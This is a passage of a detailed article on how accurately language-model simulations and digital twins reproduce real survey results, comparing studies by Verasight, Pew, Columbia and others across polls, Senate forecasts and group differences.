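| Iran operation a good use of taxpayers' money | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8% |
| Pardons for January 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Easier high-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 | 11% |
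| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 16% |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and the rich | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Federal budget tradeoff | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

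On the first two questions, THESEUS did about as well as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have, which Morris and colleagues call "genuinely impressive". On the questions with five or six options, some of the error is only in how answers split between "strongly" and "somewhat". The deportation question offered only support, oppose and don't know, so its error can't be explained this way. Because the errors on the three options must cancel out, one percentage must have been off by nearly 14 points, enough to make a comfortable majority look like a close contest.

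The comparison also somewhat favored the simulation. The human percentages came from the same pool of about 15,000 interviews that supplied the personas' political attitudes, and the weighting then matched the simulated public to that pool's party identification and past vote. THESEUS therefore started with roughly the right proportions of Democrats and Trump voters, which provide most of the information needed to estimate Trump's approval rating.

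### Newer models and more information

Verasight has repeatedly tried to reduce these errors with better models and better personas, with mixed results. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) compared four versions of their simulation on Trump approval, the generic ballot and immigration. The first was their best earlier version, which used GPT-4o. The second added step-by-step reasoning and official voting records, the third also switched to GPT-5, and the fourth also included each person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs.

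A different version was the most accurate on each question. The best one for the generic ballot came within a point of the real result, but it was the worst of the four on Trump approval, where all three upgrades did worse than the original. On immigration, GPT-5 with all the extra information still missed by 11.3 points. So a company could tune its simulation to reproduce the last election and show clients the match, without anyone knowing that the tuning had made its other results worse until someone ran the real survey.

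Step-by-step reasoning cut THESEUS's average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, but little else helped. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, and combining a GPT model with a Claude model barely changed the overall error, which suggests that the two make similar mistakes. Giving the simulated respondents current news made most answers worse. The news brief came with an estimate of national opinion, and the respondents moved toward that estimate regardless of their own politics.

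Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the topline error or the errors for groups within the sample. The average error stayed at around 11 points for party groups and around 7.5 points for racial groups.

### Groups within the public

THESEUS had a topline error of 6.6 points, but the error was 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Some of these errors canceled out in the national figures. Party groups are among the safer subgroups to report in a real poll because they are large, but they were the least accurate in THESEUS because simulated Democrats and Republicans held less partisan opinions than their real counterparts.

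How the personas were built may be partly responsible. If each persona's party, ideology and 2024 vote were estimated independently, the simulated Democrats would include too many conservatives and Trump voters, and their answers would be closer to an even split even if the language model made no mistakes.

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether "synthetic surveys" of digital twins could duplicate high-quality polls of real people in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. The report's headline answer is "Not Really". The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also varied with the AI model used.

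The Pew twins erred in a different direction from THESEUS. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis and colleagues report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 75 percent of people support a new bus lane and a simulation estimates 97 percent. The simulation identifies the majority correctly, but a city council that relied on it would underestimate the opposition. Morris and Leff had found the reverse tendency in GPT-5.2, which on average underestimated support for popular answers and overestimated it for unpopular ones.

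Pew Research Center also has an interest here, though a less direct one than Verasight's. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) promises that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But Pew also grants, in a Q&A about its methods, that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. Its remaining objection is one of principle, about whether an imitation should count as a poll.

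*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) supports the finding about groups. It compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects from crime to technology. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. On the whole, their answers were less accurate estimates of each group's views than the survey's overall average.

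Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models understated or overstated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services, their answers lacked differences that real people reported. Two models could also misrepresent the same group differently on the same question. The easiest repair, stretching or shrinking all group differences by a fixed amount, therefore would not work.

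### Fourteen Senate races

Elections held after a model's training are an even cleaner test than new polls, because their outcomes don't depend on another survey. But many impressive results are for elections that were already over. Verasight describes a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which a language model picked the right winner of the 2020 presidential race and its state results had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. States change so little between elections that copying the 2016 results would also have given a very high correlation. The simulation company StatSocial advertises in its brochure *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026) that it came within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote, which was already public when the brochure appeared.

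For the 2026 midterms, Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the election. It extended THESEUS to the states, with 1,000 personas in each. It adjusted the simulated electorate to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then had an OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. It compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

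| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The errors are in the margin between the two candidates, so they are about twice the error in either candidate's share. An 8.3-point miss could turn an actual 52–48 result into a forecast of roughly 48–52. Neither method did well. Many races in this group were close, and voters' preferences can change a lot in five weeks of a campaign.

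Both methods overestimated Republicans on average, and this lean accounts for part of their error. Subtracting the square of the lean from the square of the typical error, then taking the square root, gives the error that varied from race to race. It was about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so the simulation was only a little worse at estimating how races differed. By this calculation, roughly two-thirds of the polls' advantage in squared error came from their smaller lean.

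The polls did modestly better than the simulation. The difference in winners called was a single race, and the fourteen races took place on the same day under one national mood, so they provide much less evidence than fourteen separate elections would. The order could easily reverse in a year when the polls lean the wrong way and the simulation doesn't. Verasight answers the question in its headline with "No", which is fair for 2026, but one year's results can't establish that for elections in general.

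Compared with the CNN Voter Poll, the simulated voters usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups' votes are the hardest to infer from their past politics, and they can decide a close race. Because the simulation drew so heavily on the 2024 electorate, it may have been slow to reflect changes in voters' preferences since then.

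### Results from companies that sell simulations

Companies that sell simulated audiences report better results. One of them, Electric Twin, took part in a study that gave the same survey to its simulation and to several online samples of real people. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reports that the simulated results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. The researchers applied the same recruitment targets and weighting to all the samples and removed suspected bots. An outside polling firm ran the human surveys.

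The same study found that the human samples differed from one another by as much as 20 points on voting intention. A simulation could be 10 points from the truth and still fall within that range, so falling within it is weak evidence of accuracy. The finding casts doubt on cheap online polls more than it supports simulations. A client choosing between the two can't assume that the human sample is accurate because it contains humans. Some of this uncertainty also applies to Verasight's comparisons, which mostly treat its own panel as the truth.

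StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* replies to Verasight more directly. It accepts the large errors for subgroups but attributes them to personas that contain only demographics. StatSocial's own twins draw on hundreds of observed facts about each person's behavior. In 19 of the more than 40 surveys the company has used to check them, the average error was below 5 points. It compares this with a typical error of 5 to 6 points for opt-in online panels.

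The reply is somewhat persuasive about Verasight's first test, whose personas contained little beyond demographics and party. It is less persuasive about the later tests, which added voting history and, in one case, a real opinion, without consistent improvement. StatSocial's checks also rely on named public sources such as Pew, Gallup and the Census Bureau, whose results may well have been in a model's training data. By the company's own count, slightly more than half of the surveys had an error of 5 points or more.

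### Do the models repeat old polls?

The simplest explanation for the successes is that a model has read thousands of articles about Trump's approval rating and repeats roughly what they reported. If so, a simulation would be useless for new questions, which are the ones a client would pay to have answered. An article from Harvard's Ash Center argues instead that a chatbot, unlike an analysis of social media posts, can answer questions no one has posted about.

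Some of the evidence fits the simple explanation. The two best results in the THESEUS table are for the two questions that pollsters ask most often. The worst is for a question about a military strike that took place after the model was trained, so its training data contained no information about how much attention Americans had paid to the strike.

Repetition of earlier polls can't fully explain the models' accuracy, though. One of Morris and Leff's most accurate results, with an error of 3.8 points, was for interest in visiting a hypothetical theme park called "Trump Land", which few if any earlier polls can have asked about. Meanwhile, THESEUS missed badly on deportation and DC statehood, which pollsters have asked about for years. Bang and colleagues' test on polls from October and November 2026 also suggests that repetition isn't the only explanation, since the models did no worse on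 new polls than on old ones.

Party loyalty explains these cases better. Morris and colleagues calculate that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot, so a model given those three facts can predict those answers well whether or not it remembers a poll. The theme park is new, but anyone who knows how a person voted can guess whether they would go. DC statehood also divides the parties, but many people have never thought about it, and the model has to estimate how many of them will say they don't know. Bisbee and colleagues' simulation also did worse when the personas left out party and ideology.

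The poll results that simulations reproduce are therefore mostly on national questions where people's answers follow their party. These include some new questions, such as a first reaction to a proposal that carries a president's name. But they leave out much of what governments and companies want to learn, including what people have experienced, what they have heard about, and which of two unfamiliar options they would choose. For the questions where simulations do best, there is usually a recent poll that is free to look up.

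## Why do simulated populations misstate how much people differ?

Simulated populations can understate or overstate the differences between groups. THESEUS made Democrats and Republicans too alike, while Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

### Differences within groups and between them

Suppose a town has equal numbers of renters and homeowners and is considering a higher property tax. Among renters, 60 percent support it, and among homeowners, 40 percent do. The variance of their answers has two parts:

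total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share that supports the tax. This is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both renters and homeowners. The two group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is 0.25, and only 4 percent of it is between the groups, so whether someone rents is a poor guide to their view of the tax.

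In one hypothetical simulation of this town, every persona gives the most common answer in its group. In another, the model answers yes half the time, regardless of the persona.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Topline | Gap (points) | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Group's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 | 0 | 0.25 |
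| Persona ignored | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three rows have the same topline and total variance, so both simulations would have a topline error of zero and a ratio of standard deviations of 1. But a town council would expect a bitter fight between renters and homeowners if it trusted the first simulation, and agreement if it trusted the second. Many real simulations also have too little total variance, which researchers call under-dispersion.

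Giving the most common answer can exaggerate the gap between groups on divisive questions, but it can also erase the gap when most people in both groups give the same answer. If 90 percent of renters and 60 percent of homeowners supported the tax, the first simulation would put support at 100 percent in both groups, and the real gap of 30 points would disappear.

### Exaggerated or compressed?

Chen and colleagues found that language models exaggerated the differences between groups in almost every case they examined. For four models and for real respondents, they calculated the share of variance that lies between groups, the same measure that was 4 percent in the real town. Americans' political views account for about 10 percent of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. The most extreme case was confidence in the people who run banks,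 for which the share was about 1.5 percent among real respondents and as high as 67 percent in the simulations. Across seven political categories, the proportion of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 percent.

Such errors would mislead a company trying to find which group most favors something. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable Claude model tested, the company would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons. On an international question about whether governments or individuals should provide for people, groups with different levels of education differed by under 5 points in reality but by 74 points in a simulation.

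The typical exaggeration may be smaller than these results suggest. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full surveys, which had thousands of respondents, but simulated only about 100 per question. Small groups differ by chance, so if 100 people in seven political categories answered at random, their category would still appear to account for about 6 percent of the variance on average (6/99). The median excess on the American questions was similar, at 3 to 10 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. But chance can't explain a jump from 1.5 percent to 67 percent.

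The share of variance that lies between groups also rises if a simulation gets the average gap between groups right but makes people within each group too similar. If that share is 4 percent on a rating scale, halving the variance within groups would raise it to nearly 8 percent. Some studies may therefore disagree partly because they use different measures.

Language models also exaggerate the differences between political parties. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had language models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They then placed real and simulated respondents on a common scale based on all their answers. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones. The median excess was 120 percent for small models and 262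 percent for cloud-based ones, which include the leading commercial systems. Better models may exaggerate more. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Sonnet 4.6 also exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

By contrast, the differences between groups in THESEUS were too small in both its national poll and its Senate forecasts. Three explanations seem possible: the way the model gives its answers, the persona, and the question.

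The answer format doesn't explain much of the error. THESEUS elicited a probability for every option, and so did one of the two prompts that Chen and colleagues tested, yet the two studies' results erred in opposite directions. In Chen and colleagues' study, switching from single answers to probabilities raised Sonnet's median excess on American questions from 8 points to 10 and left it almost unchanged on international ones. For the larger of two Llama models, the switch cut the excess on international questions from 14 points to 5.

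There is better evidence that persona design affects how much simulated populations differ. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept the same four models and questions and changed only how they built the personas. They simulated 300 people per country, from six countries for questions about values and three for a personality test. When the personas specified only that someone was born and lived in a country, the simulated divergence between countries was 184 to 501 percent of the real divergence. Detailed personas, with demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle, reduced it to 14 to 59 percent.

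Those percentages make the distortion look larger than it is, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the difference between countries. When Chae and colleagues moved each country's real answers on values 20 percent closer to the average, the measure fell to 62 percent. Adjusted for this, the simple personas made countries differ about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as they really do, and the detailed ones about 0.4 to 0.8 times as much. The first range is close to what Chen and colleagues found for Sonnet, whose gaps were typically 2.3 to 2.5 times the real ones.

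Chae and colleagues drew the attributes of their detailed personas from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans had the same mix of beliefs and lifestyles as simulated Germans. THESEUS may have had a similar problem if it estimated each persona's party and ideology separately. Adding details to personas can shrink the differences between groups when those details don't vary by group as they do in real life. A team might not notice, because the detailed personas also matched each country's own answers best in most comparisons.

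The error also depends on the question. Ratto found that models overstated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, as the property tax example would predict if models favor the most common answer. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, reports that simulated respondents varied less than real ones. For three of the four groupings tested, their answers still indicated which questions would divide people, and in which direction. The simulated direction of a difference may therefore be useful even when its size is wrong.

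No study here varied the persona, the answer format and the type of question in one experiment, so how much each contributes is still unknown. For now, a company can't correct a simulated gap by assuming it is always too large or always too small.

### Where the errors come from

One possible cause is the training that makes a language model into a helpful assistant. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and tune it on people's ratings of its answers. This tuning rewards answers that people like and does little to preserve the views of a 40 percent minority.

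Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models, some base and some tuned on human feedback, with Americans' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions of answers. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for both very conservative and very liberal people. A later model tuned on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored lower for both groups, with 0.66 for the very conservative and 0.71 for the very liberal. On approval of Joe Biden, it put more than 99 percent of the probability on one side. The two models differ in more than their tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, and all nine models are now very old.

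Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) offer another explanation in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They argue that the basic objective of predicting text rewards the likelier output and so erases variety within groups. This explanation seems incomplete. If 60 percent of a group's writing favors a tax, a model gets the best average training score by giving support a probability of exactly 60 percent, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The variety is more likely to disappear later, when tuning pushes the probability toward 100 percent or when a program always takes the likeliest answer.

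*Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, a product-research study published by Nielsen Norman Group in October 2026, shows that loss of variety. The firm asked 604 tech and design professionals, and 120 simulated professionals from a commercial platform, what they would call the work of turning insights about people's needs into product recommendations. A term related to "UX", short for user experience, appeared in about 70 percent of the human answers and 84 percent of the simulated ones. The simulated answers also contained far fewer distinct terms, although 604 people would produce more than 120 in any case. Nielsen Norman Group sells user-research training and consulting, so it has a stake in the comparison.

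Wang and colleagues make a stronger argument, that a model asked to speak as a member of a group may produce an outsider's idea of one. Online text rarely states its author's race, age or disability, and when a text does mention a group, the writer may well be an outsider. When they asked GPT-4 how a person with impaired vision views immigration, it brought up not being able to see images of crowds at the border, though such a person presumably has opinions on immigration that don't concern their eyesight.

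To test this, the team recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set the answers of four models from 2023 resembled more. On a question about what life is like for the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 16 combinations for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The researchers suggest that White people seldom write about being White. The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

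Language models can stereotype even a group that features heavily in public debate. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) had five AI systems simulate a survey of 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley. In the real survey, liberals and conservatives had similar worries about technology, and centrists were the least concerned. The simulated developers instead followed a familiar left–right divide, with moderates as the sensible middle. Of the real developers, 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with only about 30 percent of the simulated ones. Miklian and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the industry's idealistic public statements.

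The five systems' results were closer to one another than to the human survey, so agreement between them did not indicate accuracy. However, the systems received the questionnaire and generated their own respondents, so personas based on the real developers might have matched the survey more closely.

Missing "don't know" answers could also widen the gaps between groups. Suppose 45 percent of renters support the property tax, 30 percent oppose it and 25 percent don't know, while 30 percent of homeowners support it, 45 percent oppose it and 25 percent don't know. The real gap in support is 15 points. If a simulation drops the undecided, support becomes 60 percent among renters and 40 percent among homeowners, a gap of 20 points. If it gives every undecided persona its group's more common view, support becomes 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 points. Morris and colleagues' first simulation produced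 almost no "don't know" answers, but none of these studies isolates the effect on group differences.

Simulated results also vary with the order of information in the prompt. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. Support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points between the highest and lowest runs, depending on the issue. Some of that difference may be ordinary randomness between runs. Chen and colleagues measured this randomness by repeating identical prompts. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 10 to 11 percent of two Claude models' predictions, far more than repetition did. Sensitivity to order makes any one estimate of a gap less reliable, but neither study shows that it consistently makes gaps larger or smaller.

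### Rare combinations

If a model relies mainly on one trait, it should do worst on people whose traits predict conflicting views. Black Republicans are an obvious test, because most Black Americans vote for Democrats. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party and used other characteristics much less accurately. In their draft, they flatly reject the idea that models can simulate people with rare profiles.

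GPT-3.5 identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, compared with 25 for White Republicans. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans, the rarer group, at 27 points versus 29. Black Republicans may be more evenly divided. If so, an error of the same size would more often put the wrong side ahead. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, which gives each survey percentage a sampling error of about 9 points and leaves the real majority uncertain on close issues.

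The bigger problem in these data is that GPT-3.5 simulated Republicans in general poorly, with an average error of 30 points, compared with 18 for Democrats. The simulation would therefore be of little use to a campaign that wanted to understand Republicans as a whole, not just Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues found a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats in every model they broke down by party, including newer ones such as GPT-5 mini (19 points against 11) and Gemini 3 Flash (33 against 20). Newer models may still do better on Black Republicans, but the draft gives figures for that group only from GPT-3.5.

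### Attempts at repair

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely answers more often. For a question with two options, it changes the odds like this:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives simulated renters a 98 percent probability of supporting the tax and homeowners 2 percent. The renters' odds are 98 to 2, or 49. At a temperature of 2, the odds become √49 = 7, or a probability of 87.5 percent. The homeowners' probability rises to 12.5 percent, so the gap is still 75 points, compared with the real gap of 20. Reaching 60 and 40 percent would take a temperature of almost 10, far above what most services allow. It would also make estimates for other questions worse. If real support for something is 95 percent and the model's estimate is 98, that temperature would lower the estimate to 60.

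Wang and colleagues found that raising the model's temperature made its answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. They also tried replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since names appear beside online text more often than labels do. Using names often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, but differences remained.

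Asking the model for probabilities improves the overall estimate but can leave the differences between groups too large, as in the Sonnet results. A company that needs only the overall estimate can use this method with more confidence than one choosing a target group.

Going back to base models would avoid the effects of preference tuning, but the apparent support for this in Santurkar and colleagues' scores should be treated with caution. Ada, a small base model, scored highest for all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. However, a model can match everyone moderately well by spreading its answers across the options, much like the simulation that ignored the persona. Shor and colleagues describe earlier research in which models' survey answers became almost uniformly random once researchers corrected for a preference for options labeled "A". Telling the models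 in Santurkar and colleagues' study which group to imitate brought only modest improvements, and every model represented some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and those over 65.

Fine-tuning on real survey answers addresses the problem more directly, because those records link each answer to the person who gave it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning makes simulations more faithful, but it also cites a study in which fine-tuned models still failed to reproduce how answers to different World Values Survey questions are related. Neumann and colleagues' fine-tuned model produced more realistic gaps between men and women but less consistent answers.

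Researchers can also give the model more information about each person without changing the model itself. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents built from people's other survey answers varied more on all four scales than those built from demographics alone. Only the respondents built from survey answers reproduced effects that depend on a combination of three traits.

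## Does knowing more about a person make the simulation more accurate?

Extra information about a person makes a simulation noticeably more accurate only when it is closely related to the question. For example, someone's views on welfare and taxes are much more useful for predicting their views on public spending than for predicting whether they would share a particular news story.

Builders of digital twins hope that hundreds of facts about a person will keep the simulation from becoming a demographic stereotype. Because each twin represents one person, a company could also sort its twins into any customer segment later, which it can't do with a single persona for "women under 30".

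### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer questioned each of them for about two hours about their life, from childhood to their views on race and policing. Sociologists had written the interview script for another project, so it wasn't tailored to the tests that followed. Each person's twin was a language model with their whole transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, in its prompt.

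The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The twins picked the same option as the participants 69 percent of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 85 percent that articles about digital twins usually quote, though nearly a third of the twins' answers were wrong.

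Much simpler simulations also did fairly well. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent of retest consistency, and one given a short paragraph the person had written about themselves reached 70 percent. The model given only demographics answered about 58 percent of the questions correctly, so the interviews closed a little under half of the gap between that figure and the retest. The interviews did not significantly improve accuracy on five economic games, in which participants made choices for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger.

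### Nineteen new studies

Researchers at Columbia University built twins from questionnaires instead. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on decision-making. The first twins built from these data reached 88 percent of retest consistency, but Ahn and colleagues later showed that little of that score reflected differences between individuals.

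Peng and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, reported in a paper now titled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and misinformation, and the team registered 164 outcomes in advance. They ran the same studies on a digital twin of each person, which was GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

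| What the model knew about the person | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| About 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. Adding fourteen demographic facts raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and adding all the other answers raised it by 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models can infer personality scores from users' text, and many models likewise gave scores close to what is typical of the population.

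The extra answers did help with ranking people. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full data, but accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic simulation might give both a 3, while their twins might give 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the twins' ratings are in the right order.

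A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. If real and simulated answers both follow a bell curve, the chance that a twin puts someone in the correct half of the population is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.20 that is 56 percent, compared with 55 percent for the demographic personas and 50 percent for a coin flip. A store choosing which customers get an offer would gain very little from replacing demographic personas with twins.

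The twins' average answers were also inaccurate, differing from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying about ten people, though the figure is closer to eight using Bang and colleagues' formula (1/0.35²). Even with this much personal detail, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Peng and colleagues also measured the distance between the sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were 0.25 away from those of the people they represented but only 0.13 away from those of the demographic personas, which the team takes as evidence of stereotyping. The comparison is somewhat biased against the twins, because human answers contain a lot of unpredictable variation that both sets of predictions lack. Even good predictions may therefore be closer to other predictions than to people's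 answers.

Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may partly result from under-dispersion, because answers near the middle of a scale are closer to the views moderates hold. The twins ranked people most accurately on questions about cognitive skills and technology, and less accurately on political questions and those where one answer was more socially acceptable than another.

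Some errors went consistently in one direction. The twins reported more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts did, and they described targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Although 85 of the 500 answers were to questions on cognitive ability, the model still used knowledge that the person lacked.

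### The model or the information?

A twin could fail because the model uses the personal information badly or because the information doesn't contain the answer. To separate these explanations, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost received the same personal data but also had to learn from other participants' real answers to each new question. It needed about 180 of those answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy.

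The twins have a real advantage in needing no answers to the new question. But even after learning from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain limited information about how people would respond in the new studies, and a better language model may not improve the predictions much. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached a correlation of 0.23. Verasight's simulations didn't improve consistently with added personal data.

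Park and colleagues, who build twins, replied in a November 2026 revision of their paper, titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested for the distortions that Peng and colleagues reported. Three of the paper's authors co-founded Simile, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company, although they collected the data before either company existed.

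Peng and colleagues had objected that nobody outside the team could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test. To address this kind of concern, the revision drops 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions.

| What Claude knew about the person | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
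| The interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% |

Twins built from both interviews and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between demographic personas and the retest. They agreed with their own person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation of no particular person 64 percent of the time. Demographic personas agreed with their own person 61 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time. The richer data also raised the spread of answers from 70 to 87 percent of the human spread and cut the average error in the mean from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. By Bang and colleagues' formula, that is equivalent to increasing a sample from about 10 respondents to about 39.

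This is good evidence that personal data can help, but the test favored the twins because they predicted answers to General Social Survey questions partly from answers to other questions in the survey, which often cover related attitudes. In the new version, the researchers withheld only the answers to the questions being predicted, and the twins reached 87 percent of retest consistency. The twins reached only 76 percent in the 2024 version, where the researchers withheld every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. The newer model may explain some of the difference.

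Interviews can also contain the answers to survey questions. Even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions, the transcripts directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twins lost only 2.3 points of accuracy when the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of the interview.

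The economic games again showed no benefit from knowing more about a person. No twin predicted the size of people's choices better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and the richer twins ranked people less well than demographic personas, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 compared with 0.56. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to how they act when money is at stake. Park and colleagues advise against collecting interview data when the interview is about fashion and the later questions are about exercise.

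### Tests in Germany and Taiwan

Companies rarely have two-hour interviews with their customers, but many have years of surveys and records. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) imitated this situation with a long-running German household survey not designed for building twins. They built twins of 500 people from basic demographics and up to 728 answers, then tested the twins on 183 other questions from the same survey.

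Using all the answers instead of just demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average and correlation by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59, which by the earlier formula puts 70 percent of people in the correct half. The researchers split the questions at random, so a test question about a person's job or home probably closely resembled some of the 728. That would explain why these twins gained so much more from personal data than the Columbia twins did. The first quarter of the added answers did not improve accuracy, and the last quarter added little to the correlation.

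*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 28 of a person's answers to a 2024 election survey in Taiwan and had them predict 14 others. Despite the title, both sets came from the same survey, and every test question had at least one related question in the prompt. For example, the models predicted trust in political parties from trust in other institutions. The models had not been trained on Taiwanese respondents' answers, but the prompt included the overall distribution of answers to each question.

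The best model got 52 percent of the answers exactly right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 47 percent, so all the personal information added about 5 points. A random forest, a method based on decision trees, scored 58 percent after training on about 960 other respondents. On average, the language models did best on which party would most improve welfare, at 67 percent. They averaged only 23 percent on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, compared with 56 percent for the random forest. That question used an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest had to match answers on the same scale.

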